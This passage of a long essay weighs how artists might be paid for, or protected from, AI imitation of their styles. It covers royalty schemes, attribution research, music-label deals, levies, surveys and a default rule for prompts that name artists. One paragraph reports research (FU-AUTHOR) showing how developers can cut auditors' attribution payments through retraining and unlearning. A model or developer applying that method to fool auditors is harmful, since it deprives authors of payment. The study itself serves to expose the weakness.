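| B, then A | $80 − $40 = $40 | $40 |
| Average | $50 | $30 |

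A receives $50 and B receives $30, which uses up the full $80. A simpler method, leave-one-out, pays each artist the value the model would lose without her work. It gives A $40 and B $20 and leaves $20 unassigned, because neither artist gets credit for anything the other could replace.

The Shapley value pays artists less when their work is similar. Suppose *n* illustrators paint so similarly that training on any one of them yields the full $80, and adding the rest yields nothing more. Only the illustrator who joins first adds value, and each comes first in 1/*n* of the possible orders of joining, so each receives $80/*n*. That is $40 each if there are two illustrators and $2 each if there are 40.

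An illustrator receives more if she adds something the others can't. If including her added $20 to the total no matter who else had joined, raising it from $80 to $100, she would receive that $20 as well as her $2. So the formula rewards a distinctive style, but only to the extent that it increases what the model can earn. Frochte's measurements suggest that many artists have close substitutes.

A payment of $2 may be a fair price for what the developer gained from any one of the 40 artists, but it is a poor measure of what each artist lost, since all 40 could lose commissions to the same model at once.

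### A royalty scheme built on the Shapley value

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, turned this rule into a royalty scheme for generative models. Nobody knows how much money a model trained on only some of the artists would have made, so they value a group of artists for a particular picture by the logarithm of the probability that a model trained only on that group's works would have generated it. They can also subtract the same figure for a model trained only on public-domain works. Then they compute each artist's Shapley value, count any negative value as zero, and divide the royalties in proportion to these values.

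Under the public-domain comparison, an artist earns nothing for features that a model could have learned from old paintings. Someone who works in an Impressionist style would earn little, even if users admired the results.

The scheme's first test used Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt as stand-ins for copyright owners. Wang and colleagues trained a model on WikiArt, a collection of about 80,000 artworks, leaving out work by those four, then fine-tuned it on different combinations of their paintings. The scheme gave the largest share to the painter whose style the picture resembled. When a prompt asked for a blend of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, it credited the painters whose styles went into the result.

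These four are unusually easy to tell apart, so the test is weak evidence of how the scheme would handle 40 fantasy illustrators. More worryingly, when Wang and colleagues treated Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google as the owners and asked the model for a Coca-Cola logo, the four brands got nearly equal shares. They take this as a good sign, because the scheme didn't favor any owner without reason. But the formula always divides all the money, so it would pay four companies for a picture that drew on their logos very little. A working version would need to be able to pay none of the owners in such cases.

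The number of models required also limits the scheme. An exact calculation needs a separate model for every combination of artists, so four artists require 16 models, counting the one with no artists, and twenty require more than a million. Wang and colleagues expect the approach to work best with a handful of owners who each control a lot of material. They warn that payments to very small sources, which would include independent illustrators, would be tiny and possibly unreliable.

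Owners could also cheat by submitting their work more than once, as the paper acknowledges. If ten similar illustrators share $80, each gets $8. If one of them registers again under a second name, the formula splits the $80 eleven ways, so she collects $14.55 and the other nine get $7.27 each.

### Can software measure influence on style?

*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) describes three approaches to attribution in generated music: estimating how much each training work contributed to an output, searching the training data for works that resemble the output, and recording which music was used as input for that generation. Resemblance doesn't prove influence, because two bands can sound alike and the model may have learned the sound from only one of them. A record of inputs is much more dependable, but it doesn't show what the model learned in training. *A Tutorial on Generative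 Models for Music Audio* (2026) concludes that even an input record combined with an audit of the output doesn't fully establish influence or what creators are owed.

Speed is becoming less of an obstacle to attribution. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) trains a search system to reproduce the results of a slow attribution method. The system finds the most influential training images for a picture in a few seconds, thousands of times faster than earlier methods.

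Style is harder to attribute reliably. For *TrueMuse*, Yu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned 648 music models on chosen samples, so that they knew what each had learned from, and used them to generate 95,456 pieces. They tested whether attribution methods could identify the right sources for melody, timbre, an artist's style or a genre. Performance varied substantially across settings, and Yu and Liu conclude that the field needs more reliable methods.

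Because a style runs through many works, it may make more sense to measure the influence of an artist's whole output than that of single pictures. *GUDA* (2026) estimates what an image model would do if it had never learned from a whole group of works, such as everything in one style. Its test prompts leave out style names and shuffle the descriptive words, so a method can't succeed by matching prompts alone. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) proposes something similar for musicians, because a catalog usually corresponds to one payee. It finds that creators and the platform can both gain from more precise attribution, and advises platforms to compare several methods before relying on one.

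Developers could also manipulate the scores, as Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) showed in *FU-AUTHOR* with a small language model. They trained the model on 20 popular out-of-copyright books, treating 15 as works whose authors were owed money and five as free to use. An independent auditor then used standard attribution methods to find the passages that had most influenced the model's output and paid their authors. At first the authors received 72 cents of each dollar.

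These methods rely on gradients, which measure how much the model would change if it trained on a passage again. A passage the model has already learned well would change it very little, so it tends to score low. Keating and colleagues trained the model further on the authors' books and made it unlearn the free ones. Under a method called TRAK, the authors' pay fell by 62.5%, and the author who lost most was down 88.6%, even though the model's writing had become more recognizably like theirs. An AI judge asked to match that writing to one of the 20 books was right 82% of the time, up from 67%.

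Unlearning in this experiment also reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the authors' text from 68% to 48%, and under another method, LoGra, the authors' payments fell by only 16.7%. Large commercial models might also respond differently. But further training on the authors' books, without any unlearning, still cut their TRAK payments by 9.1%. Developers do this kind of training for ordinary reasons, so an auditor would have trouble telling a dishonest company from one that was improving its product.

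### What stock agencies pay

Stock image agencies pay contributors for having their work in the training data, so they don't need to estimate how much each work influences what a model produces. Shutterstock set up a contributor fund in 2022, when it expanded its partnership with OpenAI. Contributors get a share of what AI companies pay for Shutterstock's datasets, based on how much of their material is included. Adobe paid its first bonus for its image generator, Firefly, in September 2023. The bonus depended on how many pictures each contributor had on Adobe Stock and how many times those pictures were licensed over a year.

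Neither formula accounts for style. A photographer with 10,000 pictures of office meetings could earn far more than an illustrator with 50 paintings that thousands of people want to imitate. Adobe counts past sales, which at least makes it less profitable to upload large numbers of pictures that nobody wants.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of a lawsuit over pirated books provides a much larger payment for inclusion. PPC Land puts it at $3,000 per work, which implies about 500,000 works. The payment compensates for piracy, so a celebrated stylist gets the same amount per book as the writer of a forgotten manual.

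Payment for style itself is rarer. In 2024 the video-editing company Kapwing opened Tess, a marketplace that fine-tuned image models on the work of consenting artists and offered them half of the revenue. Each model imitated one artist, so Kapwing did not need to work out whose style a customer had used.

### Udio and Suno

Udio, an AI music company that the major labels sued in 2024, has applied the same idea on a larger scale. It settled with Universal in October 2025 and with Warner a month later. Under the Universal deal, artists who opt in are to be paid both for training and for what users generate, according to Electronic Groove's *UMG and Udio resolve lawsuit, announce AI music platform for 2026*. Udio's new service would offer remixes, covers and new songs using the voices and compositions of people who have agreed, and would credit and pay each of them, according to Music Business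 Worldwide's *After Universal, Warner, and Merlin deals, now Udio inks licensing agreement* (2026).

Music Business Worldwide's *Udio’s licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck* reports that the planned app requires users to choose a specific artist and song every time. Udio would therefore know whose work a fan had asked for without analyzing the result. In one mode, to use the article's hypothetical example, a fan could hear a Taylor Swift song performed in the style of Charli XCX. Water & Music's *A scoop on Udio's upcoming app, Starstruck* says rights holders would earn royalties each time a fan creates something.

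Each subscription limits how many songs a user can create each month, which would also limit how much a musician could earn by having bots request her name. The participating artist's rights holder owns the songs, and they have to stay inside the app. Keeping them there protects musicians from competing with them on Spotify, but a user who wants a soundtrack for her film would have to get it elsewhere.

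Udio was still preparing Starstruck in spring 2026, and no payouts from it seem to be public. RouteNote reported that Udio had not disclosed payment rates for its deal with Merlin, which represents independent labels. Universal has since announced a similar project with the voice company ElevenLabs that will also use music from participating artists. ElevenLabs (2026) said in September that the project was still in development.

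Suno's agreement with Warner, signed in November 2025, gives users more freedom by letting them download their songs, although Suno later capped monthly downloads. Warner said at the time that its artists would control whether new AI music used their names, voices and compositions. *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the settlement also required Suno to retire its older models. Suno did so on September 9, 2026, when it released version 6. The contract therefore removed models from service, which artists' opt-outs generally can't do.

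Suno trained version 6 from scratch on licensed data from its partners and on users' preferences, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). Users express these preferences by choosing between two versions of a song. Many presumably chose between songs made by Suno's older models, so version 6 may still benefit indirectly from musicians whose recordings Suno never licensed. An attribution method that searches only the new training data would not find those musicians.

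KSL's *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* describes the product as making music "inspired by" the licensed work of participating artists. How Suno will divide money among them is less clear. Suno says it blocks artists' names in prompts, so it can't simply count requests for each musician, as Udio can.

### Levies and mandatory licenses

A levy can pay artists without requiring them to negotiate with anyone. Germany has charged one on recording equipment since the 1960s, because nobody could check what people taped at home. In 2023 the legal scholar Martin Senftleben proposed a similar charge on AI output that could replace human work. Collecting societies would use the money to support human creators.

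The German government's proposal of November 2026 resembles this. Its levy is based on the competition that artists face from generated output, but the money would go only to those who let developers train on their work for free. An illustrator who refused would get nothing, even if she lost commissions to that output.

The German plan is still only a proposal. In a nonbinding resolution in March 2026, the European Parliament called for fair payment but rejected the idea of a global license that would let companies train on everything for a fixed sum.

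India has considered going further. In December 2025 a committee set up by its industry department proposed a mandatory license for AI training. Developers could use any work they had lawfully accessed, and copyright owners could not refuse. Once a company made money from its model, it would owe a share of the revenue, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. A central organization would collect the money and distribute it through bodies representing each kind of creator. Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, dissented and preferred a copyright exception with an opt-out. The plan, which the department published for consultation, would require a change to India's copyright law.

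Like other licenses for training, the Indian plan would pay a painter nothing extra if half the model's users were asking for her style.

### How much would reach the artist?

The *Class Action Complaint* that Jason Isbell and others filed says that Suno projects $1 billion in revenue by 2028. A 5% levy on that revenue would raise $50 million, or $50 each if shared equally among a million musicians. Dividing it by streams would give most of the money to people who are already famous and leave most musicians with less than $50.

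Paying artists when prompts name them would produce larger sums, but for fewer people. At a hypothetical five cents per prompt, the roughly 93,000 early prompts that named Rutkowski would have earned him about $4,650, while an artist named twice would have earned ten cents. A few thousand dollars would matter to a freelancer, though it might not make up for losing one game cover commission.

Labels and publishers may also take much of what the AI companies pay. The day after Universal announced its settlement with Udio, the Music Artists Coalition asked how the revenue would be split and whether artists would have to consent, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff*. The law firm Manatt also asks, in *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*, whether AI income will count toward an artist's debt to the label.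 Suppose a singer still owes $50,000 on an advance and her contract gives her 20% of AI income. If the label receives $10,000 for her recordings, her share is $2,000, which the label could subtract from her debt instead of paying her.

Some of these terms are improving for songwriters. In June 2026, the National Music Publishers' Association in the United States announced template deals with Udio and another company, Klay, that independent publishers can choose to join. The deals value songs and recordings equally, according to Complete Music Update's *NMPA unveils AI licensing deals with Udio and Klay with 50/50 split* (2026). AI Musicpreneur notes that the rates for individual catalogs are still unclear, and that a musicians' union is suing Universal and Warner over payments to musicians.

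Performers have some bargaining power of their own when a service uses their voices. If courts accept the argument in the *Class Action Complaint* that a label's rights don't include a performer's identity, Udio would need a singer's own permission to offer her voice, and she could ask for direct payment instead of relying on the label to share what it receives. An illustrator whose clients own her pictures could bargain only over commercial uses of her name.

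### When payment is unwelcome

Payment may not resolve an artist's objection. Hollie Mengert said she would have refused Ogbogu Kalu's request, and Tom Waits turned down commercials that would have paid him. A check for $2 would add little to either artist's income, and it would let the company say it had compensated them. An opt-in scheme avoids this by leaving out artists who object, whereas a mandatory license pays them and allows the imitation anyway. A levy falls between the two, because it can compensate artists for lost work without implying that they agreed to anything, as long as accepting the money doesn't count as permission.

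Payment could also restrict other artists, because business habits can influence the law. If Udio agrees to pay Charli XCX when a fan requests her style, that contract gives her no claim against a singer who happens to sound similar. But the legal scholar James Gibson argued in 2007 that cautious companies buy licenses they may not need, and that courts then see an established market for licenses and become more willing to require them. Record companies' caution about samples is an example of how this habit starts.

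The same thing could happen with style. Once enough companies paid to license styles, an artist could argue that any developer who didn't pay was depriving her of normal licensing income. Judge Chhabria rejected a similar argument about training fees as circular, but the lower court in the ROSS case accepted harm to a potential market for training data. Even without a ruling, a nervous publisher might ask a young painter whose misty castles resemble Rutkowski's whether she had his permission.

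Careful contracts could reduce that risk. A company can pay Rutkowski for the use of his name, a set of well-labeled paintings, and his help in judging the results, all of which are his to sell. The contract can also state that neither side claims ownership of a style. He would still earn money when someone requested a castle by Greg Rutkowski, and other painters could still paint misty castles.

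## Who should decide when artists, users and developers disagree?

Artists disagree about what developers owe them, so a company can't settle the question by doing what artists want. The public is divided too, and most polls have covered slightly different issues, such as credit or AI-made art in general, rather than style imitation. Someone still has to set a rule, but artists, users and developers each tend to judge in their own favor.

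### What artists say

The closest thing to a direct question about style comes from Lovato and colleagues (2024), who asked artists in a survey whether AI-generated artwork in their style should "be considered your property as the original artist". In *When Algorithms Meet Artists*, Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein (2025) reanalyzed the answers of 252 practicing artists in the United States, out of 459 people in the full survey. Of the 252, 43.7% said yes, 36.1% said no and 20.2% were neutral.

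That is a lead of 19 people, which could easily be chance even in a random sample. The group also included 108 painters but only 6 illustrators and 11 digital artists, so it is weak evidence of what the people whose names appear most in prompts think. "Property" is also a strong word, and an illustrator could reject the idea of owning every picture in her style but still want developers to refuse her name.

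The artists were even more divided about fair compensation. The most popular answer, with 22.2%, was no payment as long as nobody used the work for profit. Another 19.8% would donate their work freely, 25.4% chose one of three versions of revenue sharing, and 8.7% wanted a flat fee. About half of the artists chose an answer with no payment, so a royalty scheme would not address what many of them care about.

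They also don't divide neatly into supporters and opponents of AI. While 60.6% called AI models a threat to art workers, 46.0% called them a positive development for art, and 21.8% agreed with both statements. The most widely shared view, held by 81.0%, was that developers should have to disclose what they trained their models on.

Another survey found much stronger opposition. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists, of whom 99% disliked generative AI and 85% never used it in their work. Jiang, also a professional illustrator, found many of them through personal networks and social media. The researchers acknowledge that a survey about AI's effects on the workplace may attract people with strong negative views. The two surveys differ so much that neither can be assumed to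 represent artists in general.

Writers seem more open to a deal. Publishers Weekly reports on a survey of 13,574 members of ALCS, the British authors' society. Many did not oppose AI training on their work if they gave permission (91%), received fair payment (96%) and got credit (87%). About 81% would welcome a collective license. But ALCS collects license fees, and the questions were about training rather than imitation.

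An artist's view can also change, so the answer they give a developer this year may no longer hold next year. For *Where Does the Human End?*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025, though a few dropped out. One said in 2021 that AI "felt like a toy". By 2022 many were calling its pictures garbage or soulless. Some later used it for backgrounds and rough drafts. By 2025 some had settled on stages of their work that they would always do themselves, while others were exhausted or unsure what role they had left.

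### What the public says

In February 2024, Pew Research Center asked 10,133 American adults when AI programs should have to credit their sources. For images that imitate a current artist's style, 67% said they should. Nearly as many wanted credit for imitations of a famous author who died long ago (65%), information that many news organizations had reported (61%), and a summary of facts about the US population (60%). Most people apparently want credit for nearly all uses, whether or not they involve a living artist. Pew did not ask whether artists should be able to refuse.

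Surveys by the research company Luminate found that music listeners had especially negative attitudes to new AI songs in the style or sound of an existing artist, according to Michigan Public. But Music Business Worldwide's *US consumers are ‘more wary than willing’ to engage with AI* reports that in Luminate's July 2026 study, people aged 13 to 17 were more interested than uninterested in every type of AI-assisted media, while those 55 and older were the most negative. A rule based on today's average opinion may suit neither age group for long.

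Users are a large part of that public. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 31% of American adults said they had used AI to create or edit images. None of these polls measured such users' views on whether a model should honor a prompt that names a living artist, so the evidence of those views comes mostly from what users do and what advocacy groups say on their behalf.

People's judgments also depend on what they stand to gain. *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024) found that people gave authorship and rights to the artists whose work was in the training data rather than to the company that built the model. But when they had to decide who should win a cash prize for AI art, they judged their own creations much more favorably than other people's. There is no reason to expect artists or developers to be more impartial about their own interests.

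### Testing the case for restraint

People don't need consent for everything that affects someone else. A critic may pan Hollie Mengert's drawings without asking her, and another illustrator may study them for years. Lack of consent is a common complaint, and it is most convincing when it concerns things that plainly belong to her, such as her name. Formal consent can also mean little, because an actor who needs a job has little real choice about giving it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) reports that some game companies make voice actors start every recording session by waiving control over training on their voices.

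The philosopher Trystan Goetze argues that training commercial models on artists' work without permission is a form of labor theft, as Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein note, because a company profits from the work without paying the artists. If that is right, the wrong happens when the model is trained on Greg Rutkowski's pictures, whether a user later types "Greg Rutkowski" or just "misty castle". The argument is therefore a stronger reason to pay Rutkowski than to refuse prompts that name him.

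Artists also fear for their livelihoods. In the survey for *Glaze*, 97% expected AI imitation to reduce some artists' job security, and 88% thought it would discourage new students. These were predictions from early 2023, and later studies of income did not isolate the effect of name prompts. Losing work to AI seems unfair because the product is made partly from the artists' own pictures. Losing work to a competitor isn't normally a wrong. Portrait painters, for example, lost work to photographers and had no right to stop them. The argument about lost work is also weak when nobody would have paid for the picture.

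Hardly anyone defends falsely associating an artist with a picture. A clear label can often prevent this, but crediting the artist can also cause it. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews in which some creative workers worried that credit would tie them to low-quality AI output. A caption reading "in the style of Hollie Mengert" gives her the credit that most Americans want for artists, but it can also cause the confusion she objected to. Adding that she had no part in the picture would help.

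People may also mistake an artist's own work for a machine's. One artist in the survey by Jiang and colleagues had seen others falsely accused of using AI and now records the making of most pieces as proof. An illustrator with many imitators presumably faces more of this suspicion.

Some objections remain even if nobody is deceived or loses money. Keith Haring left one of his last works, "Unfinished Painting", incomplete to represent lives interrupted by AIDS. In late 2023 someone posted a version completed by AI, which defeated the purpose of leaving it unfinished. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* describes the backlash from people who thought the AI version disrespected Haring and others who had died.

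The Studio Ghibli craze raised a similar concern about the dignity of a living artist, Hayao Miyazaki. Montclair State University (2025) describes images ranging from comedic to "patently offensive", in a style known for being cozy and handmade. Dignity can't justify giving artists a general veto, because satire often works by offending people. It matters most when an imitation makes an artist seem to support something they oppose.

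### Testing the case for honoring requests

Artists have always learned by imitating each other, and a respondent quoted in Arts Law's *Answering the AI Question*, an Australian survey, gave this as a reason not to pay artists whose work had only a small influence on an AI picture. But copying by hand changes the person who does it, whereas someone who types an artist's name into a model gets a picture and may learn nothing. A student who spends a month copying Rutkowski's dragons learns how he handles light, and probably ends up painting somewhat differently from him.

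A better tool could narrow that gap. *From Style Replication to Style Exploration* (2026) presents one that helps artists analyze a style, experiment with it and put it in a new setting. Artists consulted for the project wanted to understand the people and movements behind the works. But according to the paper, the tool also lets users generate images in other artists' styles, often without consent.

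Artists also share and inherit styles. Creative Commons' *The Complex World of Style, Copyright, and Generative AI* cites the band Silverchair, which at times sounded like a mix of Nirvana and Pearl Jam, and *Avatar: The Last Airbender*, an American show that many people mistake for Japanese anime. Neither might exist if earlier artists had owned their styles. This is a strong argument against ownership but a weaker one for honoring prompts that name an artist, since a developer can refuse prompts that name Greg Rutkowski and still let everyone generate misty castles. Creative Commons concedes that imitation on demand may devalue artists' efforts even if their income doesn't fall.

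AI imitation can also harm a shared style in ways that no individual artist can prevent. The singer SZA complained that it was "happening disproportionately with Black music" and producing "stereotypical struggle music", Michigan Public reports. Her complaint about how AI music portrays a tradition would still apply if every singer named in a prompt had consented.

Users have something to express, too. EFF's examples are a child making a comic book and someone who wants a picture for a weekly role-playing game. It says that for each image that replaces a cheap commission, countless others don't affect anyone's livelihood. This is plausible, though EFF offers no measurements. More recently, EFF (2026) listed artists who work with AI, including Nettrice Gaskins, whose portrait of the novelist Octavia Butler hung at San Francisco's airport.

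These are good reasons to keep the tools available. But nothing in EFF's descriptions suggests that the child, the player or Gaskins needed a living artist's name. A parodist has a better case for using one, because a parody fails if people can't recognize its target.

The best reason not to make style into property is probably that large firms could use contracts to take it from artists. EFF predicts that if developers needed permission to train, big employers would write that permission into their standard contracts and then use models to replace the people who had signed. Noble (2026) similarly argues in *Copyright Kills Competition* that stronger copyright won't help artists much while publishers have so much more bargaining power. A right over style could be even worse for artists, because a game publisher might require an illustrator to sign over her style, and she would then need its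 permission to keep painting the way she does.

Lawmakers could make such a right impossible to sell, but a publisher could still demand that the artist waive it. A developer that declines prompts that name living artists avoids this problem, because its refusal creates no right for a publisher to acquire.

### Do speed and scale change the moral question?

A skilled human imitator who needed 20 hours to paint a picture in Rutkowski's style could finish 100 in a 2,000-hour working year. At that rate, she would need about 930 years to paint one picture for each of the roughly 93,000 prompts that had named him by mid-September 2022.

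If one human pastiche is acceptable, one generated pastiche of the same quality, honestly labeled, seems acceptable too, because a picture isn't more wrongful when a machine makes it quickly. But 93,000 of them can make an artist's own work hard to find in search results, which no single pastiche could do. Similarly, one person taking a shortcut across a lawn does no visible damage, but thousands wear a path, even though none of them has done anything worse than the first.

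Scale seems to matter more to the developer's responsibility than to the user's. A user makes a few pictures and can't know what everyone else is doing, while the developer can see how many imitations users make in total, earns money from them and can change that number. The developer could therefore have a duty to limit imitations even if no individual user did anything wrong.

Generative models work so quickly that they can also imitate a new artist before that artist has had time to build a reputation. Human imitators needed time to study the artist's work first. SZA complained of hearing AI covers of the singer Olivia Dean when Dean had just broken through. Early in a career, a few months' head start on imitators may be worth more to an artist than a small royalty later.

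Scale isn't always bad for artists, however. *Mimetic Models* (2022) describes a hypothetical portrait artist who uses a model of her own style to make far more portraits than she could by hand. The pictures might be identical to ones a stranger generated using her name, but she would choose the customers and keep the money. EFF also notes that painters once feared the camera, which later created new kinds of work such as photojournalism. That history is a fair warning against panic, but the comparison is limited because a camera didn't let its owner make pictures in a particular living painter's style.

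### Four requests

An art student paints a still life, then asks a model for the same scene in a living painter's style so that she can compare the two. Copying the style by hand would have been legal and respectable. The generated picture doesn't replace a commission, and her classmates know where it came from. The main worry is that the model does the part she needs to practice, which is a matter for her teacher. The painter would have more reason to object if the student later posted the picture without a label.

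If a cartoonist wants to mock a famous illustrator's sentimental drawings by imitating them, the illustrator's consent should count for very little, since people rarely agree to be ridiculed. The joke also requires naming the illustrator. The cartoonist's case is weaker if they borrow the style to mock a politician, because the illustrator is then not the target. The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in the 2 Live Crew case.

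Private gifts are a hard case, and the one on which people with different values are least likely to agree. A man wants to give his mother a picture of her dog in Mengert's style for her birthday. He won't sell it, and he would probably never have commissioned Mengert, so the harm seems close to zero. But some illustrators earn their living from private commissions, including pet portraits, and thousands of such gifts make up their market. Mengert might refuse on principle, and the son might reasonably answer that what hangs in his mother's kitchen is none of Mengert's business.

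Suppose a snack company asks an illustrator to draw an advertisement. She refuses, so the company prompts a model with her name instead. Every reason for restraint applies, because she has said no, the company would profit from her style without paying her, and viewers may think she endorsed the snacks. She also loses bargaining power if the company can get nearly the same drawing without her. The company's interest in expression is weak, since it can hire someone else or choose another look. The public may also dislike the result. In Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026), 49% viewed AI-made advertisements negatively and 19% positively.

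These differences support the conditional consent that Hutiri and colleagues propose. But the student, the son and the snack company might all type the same prompt, so whoever sets the rule needs a way to deal with uses that the prompt doesn't reveal.

### Who could set the rule?

For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues interviewed 20 artists, writers and programmers and found that the slogan "consent, credit and compensation" oversimplifies these issues. They describe AI governance as divided among companies, governments and groups such as unions and nonprofits. Individual users and artists could also decide for themselves.

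| Who decides | Whose interests count | How mistakes get corrected | Power for one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer | Mainly its own and its customers' | Quickly, if it wants to | High, especially if its product dominates |
| Each user | The user's | Hardly at all, since the artist may never find out | Low |
| Each artist | Her own, but not those of users or similar artists | She changes her mind, though old pictures remain | Low, unless a client controls her choice |
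| A negotiated code | Those of the groups at the table | The parties renegotiate | Moderate, since large firms can shape the terms |
| A court | Mainly those of the parties to the case | Appeals, which can take years | Low, though rich parties can afford to wait |
| A legislature | In principle, everyone's | New laws, often slow | Low, apart from lobbying |

Developers act fastest. OpenAI announced a new rule for characters three days after it released Sora 2. But it could reverse a rule just as quickly and without telling anyone. Outsiders still can't tell whether its 2025 rule on living artists applies. Artists have no vote in the company and no right to appeal its decisions.

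Letting users decide leaves the decision to the people with the least reason to notice the harm. Letting each artist decide works better for her name than for her style, because other people paint in similar ways and have interests of their own. But individual choice has the large advantage of not imposing one answer on all artists. Whichever way a company answered the question about property for everyone, it would overrule more than a third of the artists in the survey by Lovato and colleagues.

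A negotiated code can cover details that a law would miss. EFF praises the proposal that the Writers Guild of America took into its 2023 contract talks, under which AI could help with research but couldn't replace a writer or count as source material. Screenwriters won limits on AI that year because studios needed them and they could strike together. Illustrators are in a weaker position. Only 38% of the artists surveyed by Jiang and colleagues worked in an industry with organized labor, and only 12% belonged to a union or similar body.

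Coalitions could partly make up for this. More than 40 British organizations, including the Association of Illustrators, belong to the Creative Rights in AI Coalition, according to Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein. But the Publishers Association is also a member, and publishers and illustrators may want different things once there is money to divide. Users would need seats as well, or the people writing the code could trade away users' interests.

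Courts can examine one use at a time, which suits a problem that depends so much on details. But they hear mainly from people who can afford to sue, and a ruling won by a record label may not help its singers. A speaker at a conference recorded by Silicon Flatirons (2026) observed that copyright litigation has exposed divisions between creative workers and the companies that own rights.

A legislature has the best claim to represent everyone, but only if lawmakers know what people want. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein compared artists' survey answers with 125 articles, podcasts, legal filings and other documents, and concluded that public debate leaves out most of the specific demands artists make. Their method is questionable because it sorted opposite answers to some questions into the same topic, but their practical warning still seems sound. A lawmaker who follows only the argument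 over whether AI art is "real" art won't learn that some artists want royalties while others would give their work away if nobody profited from it.

### A default for people who disagree

The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging rules by whether people would accept them without knowing their own place in society. Someone who might turn out to be Mengert, the son with the birthday present or a small developer would probably want protection from deception and from advertisements the artist had declined, as well as room for study and parody. People can agree on these four points without agreeing on whether anyone can own a style.

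For the cases still in dispute, it helps to compare the damage done by the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the share of prompts naming an artist that lead to a harmful use, *c* the damage a needless refusal does to a user, and *H* the damage a harmful picture does to the artist. Refusing does less damage overall when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently when *H* > *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

If one in 100 requests to imitate an artist is harmful, refusing them all is justified only if a harmful picture hurts the artist more than 99 times as much as a refusal hurts a user. But if the model instead offers a picture based on a general description, and the user finds it 80% as good, the user loses only a fifth as much and the threshold drops to about 20 times. People who disagree about how much an imitation hurts an artist could more easily accept this rule, because users give up less. The calculation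 assumes that the substitute doesn't hurt the artist too, so the description has to stay general.

Nobody has measured *p*, and it surely differs between a birthday card app and a service for advertising agencies. A fair default could therefore be stricter for commercial services, and at the point of sale than in a private chat. An artist's recorded choice about her name should override the default, whether her choice is stricter or more permissive, except for uses such as parody that shouldn't depend on her approval.

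The people who lose under a default also need a way to change it. A developer could publish its rule, tell users when it has replaced an artist's name with a description, and let both artists and users appeal to someone outside the company. It could also set a date for reviewing the rule, since the Chinese painters' views changed within a year or two and the models will change at least as fast. By then the developer could use its records of refusals, complaints and appeals to estimate *p* instead of guessing.
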